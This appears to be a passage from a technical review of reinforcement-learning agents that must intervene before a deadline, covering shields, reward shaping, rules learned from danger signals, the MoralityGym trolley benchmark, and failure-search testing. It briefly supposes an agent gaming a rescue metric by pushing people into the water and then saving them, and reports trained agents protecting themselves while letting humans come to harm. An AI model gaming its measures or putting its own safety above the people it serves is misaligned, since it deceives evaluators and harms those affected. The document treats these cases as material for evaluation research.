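A shield can also stop an agent from doing its ordinary work. In one of Dargasz's experiments, a person blocked the bridge. The agent made no deliveries in 1,000 episodes when Dargasz added the shield only after training, but made 1,000 deliveries when it had trained with the shield. An agent trained without the shield probably settles on a route that the shield later forbids, and has never needed to learn another.

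Jin and colleagues saw the same kind of failure on grids of 36 to 49 cells. They trained an agent on an open map and then put obstacles across its usual path, and the agent walked into them. Adding a shield that replaced each collision with a stop prevented the collisions, but the agent never reached its destination.

Their own shield lets the agent plan around the blocked actions. When the shield finds that the learned policy would soon become unsafe, it simulates the next few steps, including its own corrections, and updates a temporary copy of the action values. When it looked only at the immediate step, the agent got stuck in a loop. With one more step of lookahead, the agent found a new route, and across several starting cells it took about 6% more steps than the shortest possible path.

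In a second test, a gate stayed closed until the third time step. The simple stopping shield did best because waiting at the gate happened to be optimal. Jin and colleagues point out that this result depends on when the gate opens. In a rescue, it would also depend on how much slack the agent has when it gets there.

When a shield corrects an action during training, the learning algorithm can credit the result to the action the agent chose or to the one the shield substituted. Suppose the agent has no slack left and chooses to stand still, but the shield makes it walk. If the algorithm credits the result to standing still, as some earlier methods do, standing still will look as good as walking. The agent may then learn to rely on the shield for every rescue, and it would let people drown if the shield were switched off.

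*RECREG* avoids this by assigning a value of 0 to every blocked action. In the corridor, walking is worth 0.590 at that point and the blocked alternative is worth 0, so the agent learns to walk by itself. However, the proof behind this rule requires non-negative rewards. With a penalty of 0.2 per move, walking is worth −0.347. The agent would keep choosing the blocked action because 0 is higher, and the shield would still carry out the rescue.

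### RECREG

Most shields need a model of the environment in advance. Goodall and Belardinelli designed *RECREG* for cases where none is available. It trains a task policy to maximise the reward and, at the same time, a backup policy to minimise the probability of ever violating the specification. Before each step, the algorithm estimates the risk of taking the proposed action and then handing control to the backup policy. If this risk is too high, the backup policy chooses the action.

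In the corridor with its deadline, the agent can avoid a violation only by rescuing the person, so the backup policy would become a rescue policy. The method therefore suits a duty to act better than a shield with a fixed braking action does.

The method has three versions:

- The exact version knows the transition probabilities and calculates the risks before training.
- The model-based version estimates the probabilities by counting what happens.
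- The model-free version learns a table of risks directly.

The central theorem limits the total probability of a violation to a chosen number ε. It assumes that the backup policy already stays below ε from the starting state, and that the risks the shield accepts on individual steps add up to no more than ε. An untrained backup policy that chooses randomly among the three actions in the corridor is far from meeting the first condition, because the person drowns in about 98% of episodes. The backup policy also learns from a cost that arrives only when the duty has failed, so the shield itself has the problem of sparse and delayed feedback. The exact version avoids this problem because it can calculate the backup policy without trial and error.

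#### Two duties with deadlines

The task with the B and M cells, a gridworld called Colour Bomb V2, is the closest to an intervention. The agent earns a reward of 1 for each coloured goal it enters and then continues from a random starting cell. Each episode lasts 250 steps, and on 10% of steps a random action replaces the one the agent chose. The table shows the average reward per episode and the share of episodes without a violation. Most figures are averages over ten runs at the end of training.

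| Method | Reward | Episodes without a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, ignoring the duty | 32.7 | 0% |
| Q-learning with a fixed penalty (QL-λ) | 22.4 | 94.7% |
| CPO, a constrained method | 11.3 | 97.4% |
| RECREG, model-free | 26.5 | 97.9% |
| RECREG, model-based | 23.2 | 99.6% |
| RECREG, exact | 26.3 | 99.7% |
| ProbShield, another exact shield | 19.0 | 98.5% |

The results tables give a target of 99%, which only the model-based and exact versions of *RECREG* reached. The paper's description of the environment gives a target of 97.5%, which the model-free version also met. The model-free version earned more reward than QL-λ and CPO, with fewer violations. The exact version earned about as much reward as the model-free version and was safer, so the lack of a model seems mainly to have increased violations.

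The model-based version was much less successful in a Pac-Man game with 8,124 states. It avoided the ghost in 98.4% of episodes but collected an average reward of only 0.06, compared with 0.91 for the model-free version. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute the weaker results in large state spaces to difficulties with estimation and exploration. A shield that overestimates risk can keep an agent from doing its task nearly as much as a side-effect penalty can.

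They also built a version for video games that replaces the tables with neural networks and predicts the risks with a learned model of the game. In Seaquest, a submarine collects divers, and one specification requires it to surface within 30 steps of picking one up. *RECREG* reduced the violation rate by a factor of about seven compared with the same learning system without a shield, and kept a similar score. An older shielding method did about equally well, given the spread over five runs.

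In both tasks, the agent's own actions trigger the duty. It can avoid the ten-step deadline by staying off B cells, and the 30-step deadline by leaving the divers alone. A lifeguard, by contrast, can't choose whether somebody falls in. Neither task tests the method on a duty that begins without warning while the agent is far away.

#### Shaping with the automaton

Goodall and Belardinelli tested shaping on Colour Bomb V2 because the backup policy's feedback was sparse. They name a simpler rule as the test's specification, but the automaton they describe has 22 states, which matches the ten-step duty.

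One method, *automated shaping*, runs value iteration on the specification's automaton. States closer to a violation get higher values, and the method adds the change in value at each step to the agent's cost. The other, *cycle-based shaping*, assigns each state the length of its shortest path back to the automaton's starting state, where no duty is open.

| Learner | Automated shaping | Cycle-based shaping |
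|---|---|---|
| RECREG, model-free | slightly unstable, settled on a worse policy | more stable, reached the best policy |
| QL-λ | collapsed to the safest policy, with no reward | better safety and more reward |

Goodall and Belardinelli take the collapse as evidence that penalty methods are sensitive to small changes in the cost. The structure of the automaton may also have contributed, because with a deadline, how close a state is to a violation depends mostly on the time left. In a similar automaton for the corridor, with discount factors of 0.9 for training and 0.8 for value iteration, automated shaping would add a cost of about 0.017 on the first step of an emergency and 0.1 on the ninth, whichever way the agent walks. An agent that has rarely fulfilled the duty would learn mainly that open duties incur high costs, and on this map it can avoid them by keeping away from the B cells and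 giving up the goals. The path back to the starting state, by contrast, presumably gets shorter when the agent reaches an M cell, so cycle-based shaping reflects real progress.

This advantage would disappear in the corridor. A rescue is a single transition in the automaton, so the path back has the same length from every cell. The collapse would also look different, because an agent that does nothing there violates the specification.

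It is also unclear whether either method leaves the best policy unchanged. The printed formula discounts the next potential, but the backup policy doesn't discount its costs before a violation. If the code follows the formula, the shaping costs no longer cancel. Cycle-based shaping also assigns an infinite value to a violation, which the proof for ordinary potentials doesn't cover. The comparison covers a single gridworld, so it is better evidence of what can go wrong than of which method a designer should choose.

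Another technique in the same test, which Goodall and Belardinelli call *counterfactual experiences*, is easier to recommend. Because the automaton is known, a single step in the environment can update the estimates for every automaton state. Both learners struggled to converge without these updates. In the corridor, an agent that made a move with five steps left would also learn about making the same move with three or nine steps left.

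### Rules learned from danger signals

The designer may not know the right specification in advance. In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, Gallego (2026) lets a language model work it out from warnings. The model plans its moves in a gridworld and learns after each episode which steps were dangerous, but not why. It then writes a short list of rules for itself and tries again. Its weights don't change, so everything it has learned is in the written rules, which people can read and correct.

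Gallego used five environments from the suite by Leike and colleagues, with three runs per environment and three rounds of three episodes per run. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the median number of warnings in the last round was zero in all five. In the grid with a box that can get stuck, the model inferred that entering the box's cell was dangerous from the north but safe from the west.

A comparison group received only the task reward, and in the boat race it switched from the correct direction to the wrong one. Gallego concludes that reflection on reward alone makes agents less safe. However, this group also read in its prompt after every episode that there had been no safety warnings, even when it had done something dangerous. That false reassurance may have caused some of the damage.

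All five tasks require the agent to avoid certain actions, not to intervene, so an agent that stood still would receive no warnings. The agent receives a warning when it makes a harmful push, steps onto a button that disables the off switch, steps onto a punished tile, moves in the wrong direction or uses a harmful item.

A warning about inactivity would be harder to produce. A warning given when the person drowns marks step 10, but the agent lost its last chance to rescue them when it stood still on step 5. A monitor that marks step 5 needs the same lookahead as a shield. Gallego found that one warning for the whole episode eventually led to equally safe behaviour, though sometimes a round later. This is encouraging because a death is also one signal for the whole episode. Random false alarms on half of the harmless steps reduced performance by 15% on average and by 59% in the worst environment.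 He expects missed warnings to do more harm, but leaves both missed and delayed warnings to future work. Both seem likely for a duty to rescue, since the people who should give the warning may not have noticed the swimmer either.

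## Testing whether the agent intervenes in time

Average return is a poor measure of whether a trained agent intervenes, especially when emergencies are rare. Suppose somebody falls into the water in 1% of episodes. An agent starts two steps from a delivery tile and six from the person, and γ is 0.9. A delivery earns 1 and ends the episode, and a rescue earns 2. One agent always delivers on step 2 and ignores anybody in the water. Another rescues everybody, but in a tenth of the episodes without an emergency it wastes a step and delivers on step 3.

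| | Ignores emergencies | Rescues everybody |
|---|---|---|
| Average return in quiet episodes | 0.900 | 0.891 |
| Return in an emergency | 0.900 | 1.435 |
| Average return over all episodes | 0.900 | 0.896 |
| People rescued | 0% | 100% |

The agent that lets everybody drown has the higher average. A test of 100 ordinary episodes also has a 37% chance of containing no emergency. Putting an emergency in every test episode is more reliable, and a simulator can do this if the tester can choose where the agent and the people start.

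### What to measure

The most direct measure is the share of episodes needing a rescue in which the agent carried one out. Dargasz counts every episode in which somebody fell into the water or the agent pushed them in. With this count, an agent can raise its share by causing emergencies. If 50 people fall in and it rescues 25, its share is 50%. If it also pushes in another 50 and pulls them all out, its share rises to 75%, although it has saved nobody who would have come to harm without it. The tester can avoid this by counting only people who would have come to harm if the agent had done nothing.

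Counting people is also better than counting episodes. On Dargasz's largest map, with three bridges and four people, 602 people fell in during 577 episodes, and her reason-based agent earned 568 rescue rewards. That is 98% of the episodes, but the totals don't show how many of the 602 survived. Even a perfect record leaves some doubt. Her agent succeeded in all 631 emergencies on the smaller map, but an agent that fails in one emergency out of 200 would still have about a 4% chance of doing the same.

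The rescue share doesn't distinguish an agent that sets off at once from one that sets off at the last moment. To tell them apart, the tester can count the steps from the start of the danger to the agent's first move that shortens its path to the person. In the corridor, this delay can range from zero to four steps in a successful rescue, and an agent with a delay of four has no spare steps for getting around an obstacle.

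The delay alone can be misleading. An agent that picks randomly among moving closer, moving away and standing still wastes only two steps on average before its first useful move, but rescues the person in about 2% of episodes. Recording how many steps were left on arrival therefore helps too. Episodes in which the agent never sets off should stay in the results as "no response". Otherwise, an agent that ignores half of all emergencies and responds immediately to the rest would have an average delay of zero.

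Testers also have to weigh rescues against any harm the agent causes. They can run each episode twice from the same start, once with the trained agent and once with an agent that does nothing, and compare the number of people harmed. In one of Dargasz's tests, an agent that had trained with a person always standing on the left bridge encountered the person on the right bridge instead. It delivered all 1,000 parcels but pushed the person into the water 438 times, while an agent that did nothing would have pushed nobody.

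The last measure is the share of safe episodes in which the agent intervenes anyway. In the example at the start of this section, an agent that walks to the water in every episode before delivering would never miss an emergency. But its parcel would arrive on step 14 instead of step 2, so its return in safe episodes would drop from 0.9 to 0.254. Whether an early move is needless depends on what would have happened without it. Dargasz's combined-reward agent waited at the dangerous tile, but this was not needless because the person there always fell in.

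### The bridge under changed conditions

Dargasz trained her reason-based agent in a fully deterministic version of the bridge environment. She then tested it, without retraining, in a version where people could randomly drown on any step. Every test episode began with one person in the water and another blocking the bridge, and a collision with the second person pushed them into the water half the time. The agent delivered the parcel in every episode.

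| Chance of drowning per step | Rescue rewards in 1,000 episodes | People pushed in | Rescues expected with 2.5 steps of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 761 | 456 | 768 |
| 0.11 | 719 | 458 | 747 |
| 0.30 | 413 | 450 | 410 |

The last column, which is not from the thesis, gives the calculated number of people who would survive if each faced the risk of drowning for an average of two and a half steps. The good fit suggests that the agent behaved the same way in all three tests and that people simply died sooner. The drop of 42 rescues between the first two rows is twice the expected 21, but chance could easily account for the difference. The 587 failures in the last row are therefore not evidence that the agent did nothing. Even a perfect agent would have lost many of these people, so a fair test would compare the agent with the best achievable result as well as with doing nothing.

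An agent trained with the dangerous spot on the lower shore earned 536 rescue rewards in 537 episodes that needed a rescue. After Dargasz moved the spot to a bridge, the agent earned 99 in 396. It kept walking to the old spot while people drowned elsewhere. It still delivered every parcel, so a tester who looked only at deliveries would have missed the failure.

She then trained a new rescue network for 7,000 episodes on the changed map and left the other parts alone. The agent now earned 417 rewards, although only 396 episodes needed a rescue, the same number as before retraining. Some episodes may have contained two separate rescues, but the repeated count also makes a reporting error plausible.

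Dargasz acknowledges that training on enough different maps could have prevented the failure. The rescue network was trained from random starting positions, but the dangerous spot was always in the same place. A test that varied only the starting positions would have missed the problem.

### Trolley dilemmas in MoralityGym

*MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 98 grid environments based on the trolley problem, a philosophical thought experiment. In its standard form, a runaway trolley will hit five people unless somebody diverts it to a track where it will hit one. The benchmark has 11 layouts, each with several combinations of humans, animals and robots on the tracks. Some layouts have several trolleys, and in others the agent can save people by sacrificing itself.

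On each step, the agent moves in one of four directions, stays put or interacts with something next to it. Interacting with a lever switches the track, and interacting with a character pushes them one cell away. The agent's ordinary task is to reach a goal tile. It earns 100 for reaching the tile, loses 100 if it comes to harm, and receives a small penalty on all other steps. Once it reaches the goal, it can't act any more, even if the trolley is still moving.

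The task reward has no term for the people on the tracks. Since pulling a lever takes at least one step, the best policy under this reward is normally not to pull it. The main text gives the step penalty as 1 and the appendix gives it as 0.1, though users can change it. With the discount factor of 0.99 used in training, arriving one step later lowers the discounted return by up to 2 with the larger penalty and up to 1.1 with the smaller one, so both values discourage the agent from pulling the lever.

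#### The moral cost and the metric

A separate moral cost records violations of rules such as "do not push", as well as the number of characters harmed. The tester can add this cost to the training signal or leave it out. After training, another calculation scores the agent's behaviour, over 100 episodes by default.

The score depends on a *morality chain*, a list of norms in order of priority. Each norm gets a value M between 0 and 1, where 1 means full compliance, and the *morality metric* is their weighted average:

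metric = (w₁M₁ + w₂M₂ + … + wₖMₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

The lowest-ranked norm has a weight of 1. Each higher weight is the sum of the weights below it plus 1, all divided by a small number β. With two norms and β at 0.01, the weights are 200 and 1, so an improvement of 0.01 in the first norm outweighs perfect compliance with the second.

In one layout, the trolley will kill five people. The agent can divert it towards three others, or push one bystander in front of it. Here are the scores for a chain that puts "cause no personal harm" first and for one that puts "minimise deaths" first:

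| What the agent does | Deaths | No personal harm first | Fewest deaths first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| Pulls the lever | 3 | 0.997 | 0.403 |
| Pushes the bystander | 1 | 0.004 | 0.796 |

With the first chain, an agent that ignores the lever and lets two more people die loses only 0.002. An agent can therefore fail to intervene and still get a high morality score, just as it can still get a high average return.

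#### The agents and their scores

Rosen and colleagues tested five policies:

- Random picks actions uniformly at random.
- PPO, the algorithm from the navigation experiments described earlier, learns from the task reward alone.
- PPO Shaped learns from the task reward minus 50 times the moral cost.
- PPO-Lagrangian and CPO maximise the task reward subject to a limit of zero on the expected moral cost.

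Training lasted 500,000 steps on the two standard layouts and a million on the others, with three random seeds. The "utility" chain ranks harm to humans above harm to animals and robots. In the "dual-process" chain, a ban on harming a character by pushing takes priority over the total harm to that type of character. The two "self" chains also include the agent's own safety.

| Chain and layout | Random | PPO | PPO-Lagrangian | CPO | PPO Shaped |
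|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility: SwitchStandard | 0.297 | 0.037 | 0.024 | 0.890 | 0.935 |
| Utility: Switch5 | 0.151 | 0.185 | 0.033 | 0.610 | 0.816 |
| Utility: Switch7 | 0.051 | 0.042 | 0.042 | 0.470 | 0.786 |
| Utility: Switch2Trolley4Track | 0.117 | 0.019 | 0.019 | 0.608 | 0.834 |
| Utility: PushOrSwitch | 0.249 | 0.163 | 0.037 | 0.873 | 0.946 |
| Utility: Push2OrSwitch | 0.540 | 0.229 | 0.042 | 0.906 | 0.944 |
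| Utility and self: SwitchSelfSacrifice | 0.278 | 0.260 | 0.260 | 0.667 | 0.818 |
| Utility and self: PushOrSwitchSelfSacrifice | 0.797 | 0.471 | 0.764 | 0.831 | 0.958 |
| Dual-process: PushStandard | 0.508 | 0.520 | 0.520 | 0.764 | 0.889 |
| Dual-process: PushOrSwitch | 0.467 | 0.413 | 0.347 | 0.704 | 0.931 |
| Dual-process: Push2OrSwitch | 0.553 | 0.454 | 0.324 | 0.740 | 0.927 |
| Dual-process and self: PushSelfSacrifice | 0.818 | 0.071 | 0.266 | 0.792 | 0.977 |
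| Dual-process and self: Push3SelfSacrifice | 0.475 | 0.115 | 0.261 | 0.642 | 0.972 |
| Dual-process and self: PushOrSwitchSelfSacrifice | 0.955 | 0.192 | 0.625 | 0.849 | 0.996 |

PPO Shaped did best in all 14 rows, and PPO did worse than random behaviour in 12 of them. In the layouts with self-sacrifice, the PPO agent protected itself well but protected humans badly, as expected from a reward that subtracts 100 for harm to the agent and nothing for harm to anyone else.

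#### Did the agents pull the lever?

Rosen and colleagues don't report how often each agent pulled the lever, but we can infer this fairly clearly from the scores for SwitchStandard, the classic trolley dilemma. The only norms that matter in this layout concern who gets hit, and the agent can change that only by pulling the lever. PPO's average score of 0.037 over 12 combinations of characters therefore suggests that the trolley almost always continued on its original track, as does PPO-Lagrangian's 0.024. CPO and PPO Shaped must usually have pulled the lever in time.

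PPO's score of 0.520 on PushStandard is harder to interpret because complete inactivity should average roughly 0.5 and random behaviour averages 0.508. In six of the 12 versions, the highest-ranked relevant norm is the ban on harming by pushing, so an inactive agent scores about 1. In the other six, it is the norm against harm to the characters who matter most, so an agent that lets the trolley hit them scores about 0.

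The paper suggests that PPO failed because it struggles to prioritise the most important moral considerations without explicit constraints or reward shaping. It doesn't attribute the failure to sparse or delayed rewards. A simpler explanation is that ignoring the trolley was the best policy under the task reward. Random actions sometimes hit the lever, but training on this reward taught the agent to walk to the goal instead.

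PPO Shaped supports this explanation, because it used the same software and listed settings as PPO but included the moral cost. Harm to people adds to that cost no earlier than the collision, so the agent learned to act on a signal that was also sparse and delayed. If pulling the lever reduces the deaths from five to one out of a maximum of five, it avoids a penalty of about 40. That outweighs the penalty for roughly 20 extra steps at the larger step penalty, or 36 at the smaller one, so the paper's inconsistency probably matters little for this agent.

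PPO-Lagrangian is harder to explain because it received the moral cost and still scored 0.024. It may have settled on the direct route to the goal while the weight on the cost, which started at 0.001, was still small. That would be a learning failure of the kind described earlier, in which the agent stops trying alternatives too soon, but the paper doesn't investigate whether this happened.

The benchmark would be more useful for studying intervention if it also reported when the agents pulled the lever. A score of 0.935 could come from an agent that goes to the lever immediately or from one that reaches it just before the trolley does. Many of its dilemmas also require the agent to harm somebody to save others, which makes a failure to intervene harder to interpret than it would be in a drowning, where helping is usually the obvious choice.

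### Searching for situations in which the agent fails

Test episodes that start from the usual position may never reach the states where a mistake is fatal. *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (2022) introduced a way to find such states automatically and tested it on agents that play Super Mario Bros. A program searches for any sequence of actions that completes the level, and whenever a sequence loses a life, it backtracks and tries another action. The states on the successful route where it had to backtrack are *boundary states*, from which the agent can still succeed but a wrong action makes failure certain.

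The tester replays the route up to a boundary state, or a few steps before or after it, and then lets the trained agent take over. The test fails if the agent loses a life within a fixed number of steps, here 40. The tester repeats each test ten times because the results vary. The safest agent, which could only run and jump to the right, failed 10% of the tests that started at the boundary state, and an agent with a larger set of actions failed about 38%. Starting a few steps before or after the boundary state exposed failures that these tests missed.

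The method should transfer well to a rescue. In the corridor, if the search program always tries standing still first, it will idle for four steps, determine that any further delay is fatal, and then walk to the person. Every state on that walk is a boundary state with no time to spare. But the test has to continue until the deadline. If an agent takes control six cells from the person with six steps left, a test that stops after five steps will pass it even if it never moves.

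The study also compared an ordinary reward scheme with a sparse one. The ordinary scheme rewarded the agent for every bit of progress to the right. The sparse scheme gave it 10 for completing each of five segments or collecting a power-up, and 1 for defeating an enemy. Both subtracted 25 for losing a life. The researchers expected the sparse scheme to make agents safer, because the penalty was larger relative to the other rewards. But after 20,000 training episodes, the sparse-reward agents failed more often in all but one of the comparisons.

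For the agent with the largest set of actions, the study also compared individual boundary states. The sparse-reward version was less safe at most of them, especially early in the level, but was safe at one where the ordinary version failed. This comparison may be unfair, since the ordinary agent apparently trained for 80,000 episodes, while none of the sparse-reward agents trained for more than 40,000. The study suggests that the sparse-reward agents may simply have learned the game less well. Mario also earned rewards at several points in the level, so the rewards were considerably less sparse than a single reward for completing the level.

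Average reward predicted safety only moderately well, with a correlation of −0.7 between reward and failure rate across all agents, training stages and sets of tests with the ordinary scheme. The well-trained agent with the largest set of actions still failed often, and the study suggests that the penalty for losing a life may have been too small.

Later tools search more selectively. *FairTest* (2026) describes STARLA, which uses a genetic algorithm and a learned predictor of failure to look for bad episodes, and INDAGO, which learns from situations where the agent failed during training. *Gimitest* (2026) also lets a tester search over whole configurations of the environment. For a rescue, these could include where people fall in, which was important in Dargasz's test with the moved spot.

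*Learning from the Test* (2026) mentions another approach, which checks an agent against relaxed versions of a task. If an agent can reach a person six cells away within ten steps, it should also be able to reach someone five cells away in ten steps, or six cells away in twelve. A failure on the easier version points to a fault even if the tester doesn't know the best policy.

### Diagnosing an inactive agent

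Suppose a test shows that the agent stands still in the corridor while the person drowns. Each move carries a penalty of 0.05 and γ is 0.9. The following checks narrow down the cause.

#### Compute the best policy in a small version

The calculation must use the same reward, discount factor and rule for ending an episode as training. If the best policy is to stand still, the designer has to change the reward. Diagnosing the PPO agent in MoralityGym probably requires no more than this calculation.

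In the corridor, a direct rescue has a return of 0.356, so acting is the best policy and the agent has failed to learn it. But the small version has to keep the real distances. If the person is 12 cells away and the deadline is late enough to reach them, the rescue is worth making only if the penalty per move is less than about 0.044, so the same penalty of 0.05 would make inactivity the best policy.

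#### Start the agent next to the person

The tester starts the trained agent one cell away with five steps left, the number it would have if it had walked there directly. If the agent completes the rescue, the problem lies farther back, and the tester can find where the agent stops responding by moving the start away one cell at a time.

If the agent earns no reward from this position, the designer should test a hand-written policy on the same step. If that policy earns no reward either, the environment or the reward code has a fault. If it does earn the reward, the agent hasn't learned even the last step, and the designer can retrain it from this position. Random moves to the left and right succeed from there in 69% of episodes, so if the agent still fails after retraining, the cause isn't a lack of successes to learn from. The agent may be unable to see the person, or an added reward may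 be penalizing the last step, as the potential 10 − d did when it reduced the reward for completing the rescue to −8.

#### Remove the movement penalties

The designer now retrains the agent from the usual start without the penalty of 0.05. The calculation has already shown that acting was worthwhile, so if the agent learns to rescue the person, the penalty had discouraged it before its first success. The designer can gradually restore the penalty once the agent has learned the route. If the agent still does not move, the penalty was not the only cause.

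#### Inspect the action values

The tester compares the agent's estimates for moving towards the person and for standing still with the true values. Without the penalty, the true values at the start are 0.590 for moving and 0.531 for standing still.

| Estimates | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Close to 0 for both actions in every cell | The agent has never completed a rescue, or has forgotten the few it completed |
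| Roughly correct near the person, close to 0 farther away | The value of the rescue has not travelled back to the start |
| Negative for moving, 0 for standing still (with the penalty) | The agent has learned about the penalty but not the reward |
| Higher for moving, but the agent stands still | A shield or a programming error is replacing its choice |
| Slightly higher for standing still, both near the true values | Small errors in the estimates have reversed the order |

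The last pattern is easy to overlook because the estimates look good. At the start, the two true values differ by only 0.059, and with γ at 0.99 they would differ by less than 0.01. An agent that can see how many steps are left may recover from such an error. Once it has no time to spare, standing still is worth 0 while moving remains worth 0.590, so it will probably set off at the last moment. Without that information, the agent can't notice the change and may stand still until the person drowns.

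PPO learns a value for each state rather than for each action, so the tester can look at the agent's probability of moving towards the person and compare the estimated value of each state with the true value.

#### Lengthen the deadline

The first test is to run the trained agent with a longer deadline, without retraining it. If it now reaches the person on step 12, it was too slow rather than inactive, and its delay and route will show where it lost time. This test is most reliable if the agent can't observe how many steps remain, because an unfamiliar number could change its behaviour.

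If the agent still doesn't move, the designer retrains it with a deadline of 100 steps. Random moves to the left and right then reach a person six cells away in about 55% of episodes, compared with 6.5% under the original ten-step deadline. If the agent learns, the original deadline had made the first rescue too rare, and the designer can shorten the deadline again in stages. The agent has to pass the original test again, because it may have learned a route that takes more than ten steps. If the training log contains many rescues but the agent still doesn't move, the designer should look at credit assignment or at information missing from the agent's observations, since exploration is not the problem.
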